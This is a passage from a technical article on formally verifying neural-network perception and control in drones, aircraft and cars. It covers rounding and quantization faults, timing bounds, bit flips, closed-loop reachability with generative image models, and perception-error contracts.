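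Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and hid a fault that appears only on certain computers. They added a unit that computes a sum like the one in the braking example, and the result can switch on a hidden part of the network that changes the classification. One network recognised 98.11% of digits in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, which was sensitive to the order of the additions, scored 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten, on the same graphics processor with the same software. An acceptance test that runs images in batches could therefore pass a network that fails on a drone, where images arrive one at a time.

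Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, some in several configurations. None detected the fault that depended on numerical precision, or the hardest of the three that depended on the order of operations. These faults don't arise by accident, so a team that trains its own network is at less risk than one that buys a network or downloads its weights. The verifiers' failure shows that "sound" in their documentation describes the formulas, not the program.

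### Proofs that allow for rounding

This problem can be solved if the program always computes in the same way. Szász and colleagues point out that bound propagation is sound for the program if it follows the program's exact order of operations, precision and rounding. This requires a detailed description of the program that stays correct when someone updates a library.

Murray avoids the need to know the order by calculating the most that rounding could change the output. Let *m* be the margin by which the winning class beats another, *L* the most this margin can change per unit of input change, *ε* the permitted input change and *E* the greatest possible effect of rounding. The classification is safe if

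*m* > *Lε* + *E*

With a margin of 0.5 and *Lε* = 0.45, a verifier that ignores rounding would approve the image. If rounding could shift the margin by 0.1, the right-hand side becomes 0.55 and the check fails. The bound *E* has to hold for every permitted image, so it can be much larger than any rounding error that actually occurs. Also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring its intermediate values gives a smaller *E*. The table shows the share of test cases that passed for four of Murray's six networks.

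| Task | Ignoring rounding | 32-bit, calculated *E* | 32-bit, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Particle-physics events | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

Allowing for rounding weakens the results slightly in the first two rows and greatly in the last, where the task is closest to a camera's. The network in that row was already weak, classifying only 58% of the photographs correctly. The check takes a few milliseconds per image on a laptop. So far it has covered only fully connected networks, and it assumes that the processor follows standard floating-point rules.

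The method approved no images in 16-bit floating point. This matters for drones because 16-bit arithmetic is a common way to speed up a network on a Jetson module. Wickramasuriya and colleagues used it for the network that located their drone relative to a ship.

Another approach is to verify the program itself with general tools for finding errors in C code. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 small programs, from single functions up to whole networks with 170,000 weights. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs, a wrong answer for 3% and no answer for the rest. About one in five of their definite answers was therefore wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

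### A new rule for counterexamples

Rounding also complicates the judging of verifiers. Earlier editions of the VNN-COMP competition accepted counterexamples that broke the specification only when its limits were relaxed by a small tolerance. A property could be true as written but false with the tolerance, so the organisers could count both a proof and a counterexample for the same problem as correct.

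For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification's input constraints exactly. They then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor. If the output violated the specification, the counterexample was valid, and any verifier that had reported a proof lost points. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still got full points, but verifiers that had reported a proof were not penalized.

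Suppose a specification allows a corner error of at most 2 pixels. A verifier finds an image where it calculates an error of 2.00003 pixels, but the reference run gives 1.99998. Under the new rule, the verifier earns points, and a competitor that reported a proof also keeps its points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference run also rounds, so two correct programs could still disagree about a case this close to the limit.

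### Verifying networks that use integers

Quantization removes part of the problem. Integer sums are exact and come out the same in any order, as long as no total overflows, so an 8-bit network can give identical results on every chip that uses the same rounding rules. But quantization changes the network, so the quantized version needs its own proof.

A proof about a network that uses one number of bits doesn't carry over to another number, even a larger one. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner use the number 5/16, or 0.3125, to show why in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* Suppose a drone's network outputs this number as a score, the drone brakes when the stored score is above 0.3, and the program rounds to the nearest value it can store. The drone brakes with one fractional bit, because the score rounds to 0.5, but not with two, because it rounds to 0.25.

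| Binary digits after the point | Stored value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Brake |
| 2 | 0.25 | Don't brake |
| 3 | 0.375 | Brake |
| Exact | 0.3125 | Brake |

Storing a network's numbers more precisely can make it less robust. Giacobbe and colleagues constructed a small network that withstands every permitted input change when its numbers are rounded to one or three binary digits after the point, but not when they are rounded to two. More bits reduce the rounding error, so they usually help, but engineers cannot assume that an 8-bit version is safe because the 6-bit and 10-bit versions passed their tests.

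Giacobbe and colleagues also built a verifier that models each integer operation exactly. On a digit classifier with 890 units, it took a median of 3 hours 41 minutes, and up to 16 hours, to find an attack. Later verifiers are faster. *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023) describes one for networks quantized with PyTorch, a widely used library. It combines quickly computed bounds, a search for counterexamples and an exact integer optimisation. The table gives its results on 100 digit images of 28 × 28 pixels, with a limit of 30 minutes per image. In the remaining cases, the verifier found a counterexample or the network misclassified the original image.

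| Hidden layers | Weights | Proved, changes up to 4 levels | Undecided | Proved, changes up to 8 levels | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 units | 79,000 | 96% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2 × 100 units | 89,000 | 95% | 3% | 79% | 16% |
| 2 × 256 units | 269,000 | 90% | 8% | 41% | 51% |
| 2 × 512 units | 669,000 | 88% | 11% | 16% | 82% |

The largest of these has twice as many weights as PULP-Dronet, the steering network for small drones, but is much easier to verify. It uses each weight once per image, so it needs about 0.67 million multiplications, compared with PULP-Dronet's 41 million. In principle, integers make verification neither easier nor harder. In *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) proved that the problem is NP-complete for a fixed number of bits, as it is for exact arithmetic, so no known method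 solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the network's size.

Engineers could also keep the proof about the original network and prove a limit on how far the quantized version's output can differ from the original's. If the original places a runway corner within 1.5 pixels of its true position and the two outputs never differ by more than 0.5 pixels, the quantized version is within 2 pixels. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) calculates such limits by finding the possible outputs of each version and subtracting one set from the other. The method was tested on ACAS Xu networks, which have six layers of 50 units, quantized to 6, 8 and 10 bits.

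For the smallest range of inputs, the bound on the difference between the versions was 1.4 units wide on average and took about a tenth of a second to calculate. For a range nearly nine times as large, it was 706 units wide. An older method gave a wider bound on the small range (8.5 units) and a narrower one on the large range (435 units). The actual differences may be far smaller than these bounds, but a bound is useful only if it is narrower than the gap between the best and second-best scores, and one that grows 500-fold soon exceeds that gap. The approach is therefore practical for small input ranges on a small network, but still far from handling an image with thousands of pixels.

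### The ACAS Xu networks in a closed loop

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system originally looked up its turn advice in a table of more than 2 GB, too large for many aircraft computers. Researchers compressed the table to about 3 MB by training 45 small networks to reproduce it. These networks are controllers and receive no camera images.

The ACAS Xu problems that verifiers can now settle concern single decisions, such as whether a network advises a turn when the other aircraft is far away. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran asked whether an aircraft avoids a collision if it follows the advice over a series of decisions. They divided the possible situations into small cells, started from the cells in which the aircraft collide, and worked backwards to find every cell that could lead to a collision. When the search reached a starting position that should have been safe, they made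 the cells smaller until they either ruled out the collision or reproduced it with the original networks.

"Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe" found scenarios in which aircraft collide, even under assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant compliance with each instruction, and another aircraft that flew straight. The result shows that a compressed controller can satisfy many separate rules and still steer one aircraft into another. Because the networks came from an early prototype, it does not show that the collision-avoidance system itself is unsafe.

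### Proving that the answer arrives in time

The worst-case execution time is an upper limit on how long a program can take on given hardware. Measuring the program gives only the longest time observed so far. If 10,000 runs all finish within 30 ms, the rate of slower runs could still plausibly be 3 in 10,000. At 30 images a second, that rate would mean one late output about every two minutes.

Static analysis calculates an upper limit on a program's running time without running it. An analysis tool follows every path through the compiled code and adds up the longest time each instruction could take on a model of the processor. Most networks suit this method because they perform the same operations for every image. For networks that can stop early, such as LightGlue, the analysis has to assume that every stage runs.

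The hardware is harder to model than the network. Many processors have a cache, a small, fast memory that keeps recently used data, so whether a weight is in the cache depends on what the processor did before. Suppose reading a weight takes 1 clock cycle from the cache and 101 cycles from slower memory. Reading the 9,216 weights of the convolutional layer described earlier then takes between about 9,000 and 930,000 cycles, or 0.025 to 2.5 ms at 370 million cycles per second. The real gap is smaller because caches fetch several neighbouring values at once, but anyone analysing the timing has to assume the slow case if they cannot predict the cache's contents.

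Other programs also cause delays, because they compete for the same memory and processor cores. When Wickramasuriya and colleagues ran their network without the flight controller, its average time per image fell from 0.21 to 0.18 s. Static analysis is difficult on graphics processors because it requires details of how the chips share out work between programs, and manufacturers publish little about this.

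Heat adds further variation. Wickramasuriya and colleagues describe how a system that starts at 8.7 updates per second can slow to 8.55 over two hours. They therefore made the software pause briefly after each image to hold a steady 8.5, and flew the drone with a deliberately long delay. This is a sensible engineering margin but not a proven limit, since the measurements don't rule out a longer delay on a hotter day or with a busier processor.

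Engineers can make a network's running time easier to bound by giving up some speed. On a chip such as the GAP9, software decides what goes into the fast memory, so an analysis tool can work out where each weight is. A fixed schedule gives every program its own time slots, which keeps the flight controller from delaying the network but leaves the processor idle when a program finishes early. Code generators such as ACETONE, from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, turn a trained network into plain C code with fixed loops and memory. An engineer can trace each loop back to a layer, and an analysis tool can calculate how long it takes. The code also adds numbers in a known order, as a sound proof about rounding requires, if the compiler preserves that order. Such code is usually slower than a manufacturer's optimised library, so a network that meets its deadline on average with the library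 may miss it with the generated code.

Where no proven limit exists, a watchdog can at least detect a late output. A watchdog is an independent timer that triggers a fallback unless the program resets it regularly, much like Ingenuity's check for missing navigation updates. The time it waits counts towards the delay. In the earlier braking example, a drone flying at 2.2 m/s could tolerate a delay of 0.13 s, so a watchdog that waits 0.1 s leaves only 0.03 s for the fallback to start braking.

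### Flipped bits

A proof also assumes that the weights in memory are the ones the verifier checked. Radiation can flip a bit in a memory chip from 0 to 1 or back without damaging the chip. These flips, called soft errors, are more frequent at flight altitude than on the ground, and more frequent still in space. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues note in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* that chips for neural networks are often vulnerable because they contain so much buffer memory.

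The effect depends on which bit flips and how the program stores its numbers.

| Format | Original value | Lowest bit flipped | Most harmful bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer | 3 | 2 | −125 |
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | 0.50000006 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

In floating point, a single bit flip can make one weight so large that it dominates the layer's output. Quantizing to 8-bit integers limits the change to 128 steps, about half the range of the weights, though an error of that size can still matter. A flip in an activation, one of the numbers passed between layers, normally affects one image, whereas a flip in a weight affects every image until the computer reloads the weight. In a convolutional layer, a flipped weight also affects every position in the image.

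Sanghyun Hong and colleagues measured the effect of bit flips on 19 image classifiers in *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019). In most of them, flipping a single bit in at least one weight destroyed more than 90% of the accuracy. They estimated that 40% to 50% of the weights contained a bit whose flip would reduce accuracy by more than 10%. Random errors are less dangerous than these figures suggest, because if each vulnerable weight has one such bit among its 32, a random flip hits one about 1.4% of the time. An attacker who can choose the bit is a greater threat, and work such as *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) extends formal verification to this case.

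Protecting the stored weights against errors takes extra memory, time or both. A common error-correcting code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data, which is enough to repair any single flipped bit among them. For PULP-Dronet's 0.32 MB of weights, the check bits take another 0.04 MB. A checksum, a short number calculated from all the weights, needs almost no memory. The computer can recalculate it to detect a changed weight, then reload the weights from permanent storage. Neither method catches an error that occurs during a calculation.

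Triple redundancy computes everything three times and takes the majority result. Using three separate processors triples the hardware and adds weight, which is a serious problem on a small drone. One processor can instead run the network three times in a row, but PULP-Dronet takes about 53 ms per image at its fastest, so three runs take about 158 ms, more than the 130 ms available in the braking example. Triple redundancy also can't correct mistakes the network has learned, because all three copies will make the same ones, such as classifying a motorway as a runway.

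Forsberg and colleagues describe a method that needs fewer computing resources, in which a very small second network monitors the main one for signs of an error. Engineers can triplicate the second network with little extra computation because it is so small. The method worked well in a test on road signs, but the second network needs separate training, and engineers then have to justify both networks.

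Spacecraft designers often choose radiation-hardened processors, which resist bit flips but are many years behind ordinary chips in speed. The main computer of the Perseverance rover runs at up to 200 MHz. The Ingenuity helicopter's camera software needed far more computing power, so the helicopter used a phone processor with four cores running at more than 2,000 MHz. The designers accepted that this processor might fail and left rotor control to two sturdier microcontrollers, one of which could take over from the other.

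## Can a proof include what the camera sees?

A proof about a perception network starts from a given set of images. A proof about the whole vehicle also has to establish which images can occur. In the closed loop, the vehicle's state *x* (for a taxiing aircraft, its position and heading) changes at each step according to

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *D*(*x*ₖ, *C*(*P*(*x*ₖ, *e*ₖ)))

*P* is the camera, *C* is the network and controller that turn the image into a command, and *D* is the vehicle's motion. The letter *e* stands for everything else that affects the image, such as light, weather and skid marks. Engineers can write formulas for *C* and *D*, but not for *P*.

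Nobody can define the set of all images that show a car 5 m ahead. But the set of images that a particular generator produces for that distance is mathematically precise, because the generator is a formula, as Cai, Fan and Bak explain in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). Researchers therefore replace the camera with an image generator and try to prove that the resulting control loop is safe.

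### Reachable sets and why they grow

The reachable set contains every state the vehicle can reach from given starting states. If it contains no unsafe states, the vehicle is safe. Verifiers can rarely calculate this set exactly, so they calculate a larger set that contains it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the vehicle is still proven safe; otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

The excess can grow quickly. Suppose a vehicle is 1 to 2 m from its centre line, and at each step it measures this distance perfectly and moves back by half of it. After one step it is 0.5 to 1 m away. A simple verifier first calculates the range of commands, 0.5 to 1 m, and then subtracts it from the range of positions. The result includes a vehicle at 1 m that moves back 1 m and one at 2 m that moves back only 0.5 m, so the calculated range is 0 to 1.5 m. The true range has halved, but the calculated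 one is 1.5 times as wide. After ten steps, the calculated range is 58 m wide and the true one is 1 mm.

Dividing the states into small cells reduces this error. With cells 0.1 m wide, a vehicle between 1.9 and 2.0 m moves back by 0.95 to 1.0 m, which puts it between 0.9 and 1.05 m. All ten cells together give 0.45 to 1.05 m, close to the true range. The verifier then rounds the result outwards to whole cells, 0.4 to 1.1 m, so that it can repeat the calculation. Cai and colleagues use "one-step error" for the error from separating state and command, and "multi-step error" for the error from repeated rounding.

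### A generative network for a taxiing aircraft

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this method to a Cessna that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. Software shrinks each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels. A network known as TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line, *p*, in metres, and its heading error, *θ*, in degrees. The steering angle is then

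*φ* = −0.74*p* − 0.44*θ*

An aircraft that is 2 m off the centre line and points 5° further away from it steers back by 3.7°.

To model the camera, the researchers collected 10,000 images from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, taken at random positions and headings on a 200 m stretch of runway, and used them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other, a generator that produces images and a discriminator that learns to distinguish them from the simulator's. The generator's inputs are *p*, *θ* and two latent variables. The latent variables account for differences between images taken at the same *p* and *θ*, such as whether a dash of the centre line or a gap between dashes is in view.

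This generator was too complex for the verifier, so the researchers trained a smaller network to reproduce its images. They also tried training a small generator directly against the discriminator, but it seemed to produce only views of the gaps between the dashes, so a proof based on it would have left out every view of a dash.

Because the generator's output is TaxiNet's input, the two form a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels. This makes it feasible to split the input range, which is impractical for images. The researchers divided the states into 16,384 cells, each 0.17 m by 0.47°, and calculated the smallest and largest steering angle in each cell across all permitted values of the latent variables. They used these angles to calculate which cells the aircraft could enter next.

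The proof shows that an aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error. The undecided starting states on the runway were near its edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards and probably too little room to turn back. The researchers also calculated the reachable set for all starts within 10 m of the centre line and 10° of the right heading. After 16 s the set had shrunk to a small region near the centre line and stopped changing, so the result holds for all later times. But the training images show only 200 m of runway, which the aircraft covers in 40 s.

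Cai and colleagues verified the same system with less over-approximation. They calculated the combined network's possible outputs exactly, kept track of which states lead to which commands, and used a separate method to calculate the resulting motion. This reduces the one-step error. They calculated the motion separately because, when they tried adding it to the network as an extra layer, the verifier's bounds on a tangent in the equations of motion became infinite. They also carried the calculation through two steps at a time, so the verifier rounds to whole cells less often.

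| Method | Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | Cells in the final set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' method | 55 | 661 | – |
| Link preserved, one step at a time | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
| Link preserved, two steps at a time | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The two-step method took 77 times as long as the one-step method. But when Cai and colleagues doubled the width and height of the cells, only the two-step method could still prove that the aircraft stays on the runway.

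### A braking car that never seems to stop

Cai and colleagues also tried to verify a car that brakes for a stationary vehicle. A GAN generates 32 × 32 images from the distance to that vehicle, and the controller issues a braking command 20 times a second. They divided distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells of 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

The one-step method could not prove a single cell safe, even for a car that was almost 60 m away and barely moving. At 0.3 m/s, the car moves 1.5 cm between commands. If it starts at the edge of its cell, it crosses into the next one, and the verifier must then assume it could be anywhere in that cell, including at the far edge. The calculated set of possible positions therefore advances by a whole cell, 0.6 m, at every step. After about five seconds, the set reaches the stationary vehicle, although such a slow car would really stop almost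 at once.

Joining two steps into one larger network let the verifier prove 384 cells safe, and joining three raised this to 2,669. Simulations found collisions from another 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. When the controller issued only 10 commands a second, the undecided share fell from 39% to 7%, because the car moved further between commands and the verifier rounded less often. At 5 commands a second, it fell to 3.5%. But the slower controllers were slightly more dangerous. The number of cells with a simulated collision rose by 1.7% at 10 commands a second and 4.4% at 5, so the share of cells proved safe is a poor basis for choosing a control rate.

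### Geometric camera models

Some scenes are simple enough to describe with geometry. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) models a runway as two lines 40 m apart and 3,000 m long, seen by an ideal camera that produces 16 × 16 images of black and white pixels. A point *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead appears at a distance from the image centre proportional to *X*/*Z*. A ReLU network cannot compute this division exactly, because it can only combine straight-line pieces. The paper avoids the problem by describing the aircraft's position by where the ends of the runway lines appear in the image.

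A pixel is then white if a runway line crosses one of its four edges. Testing for a crossing takes only sums and absolute values, which a ReLU network can compute exactly. The researchers could therefore write the camera as a network of about 35,000 units, with weights set by hand, and join it to the landing network. Unlike a GAN, this network reproduces the ideal camera's images exactly.

They divided the possible views into 4,096 regions. From the aircraft's equations of motion, they calculated how much the pitch command could vary within a region without breaking the safety rule. A verifier then checked that the network stayed within this limit. Calculating the limit took 2,000 to 7,000 s for each value they tried. The check took 76 s per region on average, or about 3.6 days for all 4,096.

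The network passed, but the rule required only that the aircraft avoid one unsafe state, 200 m high and 800 m along the runway with a steep pitch. The analysis covered 2 s of flight, in steps of 0.1 s. The result therefore does not establish that the aircraft lands safely. The model also leaves out wind and image noise, and assumes that the aircraft always points towards the runway.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, extend the geometric approach to scenes with several moving parts. They divide the image into objects, such as a cart and the pole balanced on it, and describe how each one shifts or rotates as the state changes. For each pixel, they calculate lower and upper bounds on its value that are linear in these movements. They then combine the objects into one image, accounting for which object covers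 which.

These formulas partly preserve how pixels change together. When a pole tilts, the pixels on one side of it darken as those on the other side brighten. A specification that lets every pixel vary independently, like the one for MetaRoom in the verification competition, also includes images in which both sides darken.

The method handled colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels in three standard control exercises: a cart with a pole, a pendulum and a two-part swinging arm. Calculating the bounds for the largest images took 4 s for the pendulum, 17 s for the cart and 26 s for the arm. The reachable sets were useful for several steps ahead and then loosened, most quickly for the arm with the largest images. The researchers do not report proving any region of starting states safe. Engineers must also be able to divide the scene into objects with known movements, which is harder for a forest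 than for a drawing of a cart.

### World models

A world model is a network that has learned to generate what a vehicle would observe. In verification, it has the same role as the taxiing study's GAN, but it is trained by comparing each generated image directly with the recorded one.

*Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes the latent variables, so each state produces exactly one 96 × 96 image. This reduces over-approximation, and the reachable sets computed from the same starting sets were 2 to 637 times smaller than with a GAN. The table shows how much of each starting region remained undecided when time ran out.

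| Task | Quantities that vary | Time limit | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car up a hill | 2 | 400 s | 1.0% |
| Swing a pendulum | 2 | 400 s | 4.3% |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | 800 s | 8.2% |
| Brake for a stopped vehicle | 4 | 800 s | 55.6% |

Each proof covers 20 steps, which is 0.4 s for the cart and 2 s for the braking car. On average, 67% to 78% of the over-approximation came from the image model and controller, and the rest came from the equations of motion. Better image models and tighter bounds on the network would therefore reduce it more than better calculations of the vehicle's movement.

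Training also penalised the world model when the controller responded differently to a generated image than to the recorded one. In the hill-climbing task, this penalty reduced the average difference between the controller's two commands from 0.25 to 0.02. If the penalty has too much weight, the generated images become much less accurate while the controller's responses stay about the same. The model then fits one controller instead of the camera, so engineers could not safely reuse it after retraining the controller.

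Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, kept a latent variable but made it represent a physical quantity, the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°. They trained the model on 32 × 32 colour images from CARLA, a driving simulator, and applied it to the same braking problem as Cai and colleagues.

They also improved the verification method. They first searched for collisions by simulation, then calculated reachable sets forwards from each remaining cell. If this was inconclusive, they worked backwards from a collision to find the states that could lead to one, and checked whether the forward set included any of them. The table gives the results for 10,000 cells with 20 commands a second.

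| Image model | Verified by | Proved safe | Collision found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells in the last row, and they estimate that doing so would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

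Most of the collisions reveal little about perception, because no controller could have avoided them. The modelled car can decelerate by at most 7.9 m/s², so at 20 m/s it needs 25 m to stop. A collision is unavoidable from about 31% of the grid, and simulations found collisions in 35% of cells. The proved cells are more informative, because they show that the controller brakes in time in nearly every case where braking can still prevent a collision, at least with the greyscale GAN.

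The more accurate network was harder to verify. A small convolutional network had an average distance error of 0.38 m, and the researchers could prove 120 cells safe with it in 10 GPU-hours. A larger network with attention layers had an error of 0.17 m, but they could prove only 10 cells safe in the same time. They used the small network for the colour results in the table.

### From the image model to the real camera

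The main objection to all these proofs is that they cover an image model, not the camera. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a system that is safe with generated images may be unsafe in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues write that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera it replaces. The models imitate simulators such as X-Plane and CARLA, which in turn imitate the world. Comparing generated images with simulator images addresses only the gap between model and simulator, not the gap between simulator and world.

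One response is to measure how well the generator reproduces known images. For each of their 10,000 training images, Katz and colleagues calculated the closest image the generator could produce. The worst match had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. They also simulated taxiing from nine starting positions with both kinds of image, and the paths looked similar. These checks can reveal a generator that leaves out part of the runway, as the failed small generator did. But the researchers had trained the generator on the same images, so the checks don't show how well it covers new ones.

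A small difference between images can also cause a large difference in the network's output. Akinwande and colleagues compared generated images with simulator images at the same state, setting any latent variables without a physical meaning to the middle of their range. The typical error per pixel was about 10 grey levels out of 255 for the taxiing generator, 30 for the colour braking model and 47 for the greyscale GAN. A proof could allow for this mismatch by also covering every image within a certain distance of a generated one. Katz and colleagues suggest this combination for future work, but errors this large would make such a proof difficult, since verifiers often struggle to prove that a network withstands arbitrary changes of 8 levels.

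Latent variables address a different part of the objection by letting a proof cover several possible images for each state. The amount of variation they add depends on the range the researchers choose. Katz and colleagues reduced theirs from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced unrealistic images near the limits. The range for the greyscale braking GAN is far narrower. Its generator is designed to take four latent variables drawn from a standard normal distribution, but the proofs cover only values within 0.01 of zero. All four variables fall in that range in about four of every billion random draws, so the complete result for this GAN covers almost none of the variation it was built to produce.

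A physical latent variable at least lets engineers tell which conditions the proof covers. The colour braking model covers every height of the sun and lets it change from one step to the next, which is stricter than reality requires. It does not cover rain, dirt on the lens or a different type of vehicle ahead, and its training images come from a single simulated town. Adding a variable for each of these would slow verification and require images of every combination.

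Researchers can also bound the mismatch statistically by comparing how the vehicle moves instead of how the images look. In the first version of their paper, Geng and colleagues proposed running the system with the original camera and with the world model from the same random starting states. Conformal prediction would then use the differences between the paths to calculate a bound that holds for a new run with a chosen probability. If the paths differ by at most 0.3 m with 95% probability, and the reachable set stays 0.5 m away from a wall, the vehicle avoids the wall with at least 95% probability. The bound covers every cause of mismatch that appears in the test runs, but only for starting states and conditions like those in the tests. It also provides a probability instead of a guarantee for every starting state, and 95% is far below what aviation requires. A revised version of the paper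 leaves the statistical bound to future work.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds the statistics into the model. It gives a range for the probability of moving from each state to each other state, instead of generating images. In two case studies, the model included every path that the actual system took, but it was very cautious because only about a fifth of all the transitions appeared in both the model and the system. When the vehicle moves to a new environment, engineers check whether the model still fits new data. This can reveal that a proof no longer applies, but only after the vehicle has collected data there.

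More realistic image models could narrow the gap between simulation and the real world. Neural radiance fields and Gaussian splats reconstruct a 3D scene from photographs and can show it from new viewpoints. Drone researchers already use them to train networks for real flights. According to the same paper, it remains an open question whether such a reconstruction can soundly represent what a real camera would see.

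## Can safety be proved from a limit on perception error?

Engineers can also leave the camera out of the proof by assuming that the perception error stays within a stated limit and proving that the vehicle is safe under every error within it. This proof involves only a few numbers, such as a position and an angle, whereas Estornell and colleagues had to bound every pixel of every possible view. The network can therefore be of any size. The difficult part is then gathering evidence that the real network stays within the limit.

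### Following a line

Suppose a vehicle is a distance *p* to one side of its intended path. The network reports *p* + *e*, where *e* is the error, and the vehicle moves back by a fraction *K* of the reported deviation, with *K* between 0 and 1. Its new deviation is

*p*′ = *p* − *K*(*p* + *e*) = (1 − *K*)*p* − *Ke*

If the size of the error never exceeds *E*, then

|*p*′| ≤ (1 − *K*)|*p*| + *KE*

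Subtracting *E* from both sides gives |*p*′| − *E* ≤ (1 − *K*)(|*p*| − *E*). Any excess over *E* is therefore multiplied by at most 1 − *K* at every step, and a vehicle that is already within *E* of its path stays there. With *K* = 0.5 and *E* = 0.4 m, a vehicle that starts 2 m off is at most 1.2 m off after one step, 0.8 m after two and 0.45 m after five. It never gets further away than 2 m, so the limit on perception error only has to hold within 2 m of the path.

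Networks are often less accurate far from the path, where they have seen fewer training images. Suppose the error is at most *a*|*p*| + *b*. The same steps give

|*p*′| ≤ (1 − *K*(1 − *a*))|*p*| + *Kb*

If *a* is below 1, the deviation settles within *b*/(1 − *a*). With *b* = 0.4 m, that is 0.5 m for *a* = 0.2 but 4 m for *a* = 0.9. At *a* = 1 there is no guarantee, because the limit then allows a network that always reports "on the path". Such a network has an error of −*p*, and the vehicle never corrects its position.

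### Flying home

A similar argument explains why Bee-Nav, the tiny network that guides a drone home, can tolerate large errors. If a drone flies at speed *v* and its heading is off by an angle *f* from the true direction of home, the part of its velocity that points home is *v* cos *f*. Its distance from home, *D*, therefore changes at the rate

d*D*/d*t* = −*v* cos *f*

The distance shrinks whenever *f* is below 90°. With a constant error of 40°, the drone approaches at 77% of its speed and its path is 1.3 times as long as the straight line. With an error of 80°, the path is 5.8 times as long.

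Bee-Nav moves in steps, which makes the condition slightly stricter. After a step of length *s*, the squared distance to home is *D*² + *s*² − 2*Ds* cos *f*, which is smaller than before only if *s* < 2*D* cos *f*. In the indoor flights by Ou and colleagues, the direction errors were mostly below 40° and the distance errors mostly below 1.5 m. With a direction error of 40° and a distance overestimate of 1.5 m, the drone still gets closer with every step until it is about 0.2 m from home, well inside the 0.5 m that counted as success. But the 40° figure only describes most of the direction errors in those flights, so larger errors remain possible.

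The derivation also treats the drone as a point in empty, still air. In a real flight, the direct way home may lead through a tree, a headwind reduces *v*, and a wind that tilts the camera can increase *f*. A single direction error above 90° does little harm because it moves the drone away by only one step, but repeated errors in the same place are worse. A network gives nearly the same output for the same view, so a drone that returns to a spot where it made an error makes the same error again. In simulated forests, the flights that failed typically got stuck outside the learned area, near trees that blocked the view.

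### How much error can the controller tolerate?

Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign developed this approach for networks that process camera images. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) started from the safety requirement and calculated how much perception error it allows. They simulated a small electric vehicle that uses LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings, to stay in its lane. They divided the positions within 1.2 m of the lane centre and the headings within 15° into up to 160 cells. For each cell they collected at least 300 images, covering three types of road and two lighting conditions, and fitted a formula for the network's typical output. This typical output often differed from the true value, by an amount that varied across the cells.

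Software then searched for the smallest departure from the typical output that would make the vehicle's tracking error (its sideways deviation and heading combined) grow in the next step. Any smaller departure is safe, which the program-checking tool CBMC confirmed for the controller's C code combined with a model of the vehicle's motion.

In several of the smallest cells, more than 90% of the network's outputs were within the safe distance, but near the lane centre almost none were. The low share near the centre isn't dangerous. In the line-following example, a vehicle exactly on its path that receives an error of 0.4 m moves 0.2 m off, so its deviation grows but stays within the limit. Near the centre, it is therefore impossible to prove that the deviation never grows, but easy to prove that it stays below 0.4 m. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the share of safe outputs as the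 probability that the vehicle is safe, because the share depends on which positions and conditions they sampled.

### Learning a contract from data

A perception contract combines the two halves of the argument. For every true state *x*, it specifies a set *M*(*x*) of outputs the network may produce. The contract requires both *conformance*, meaning the network's real output lies in *M*(*x*) under all permitted conditions, and *correctness*, meaning the vehicle is safe whichever output in *M*(*x*) it receives. A larger set makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder.

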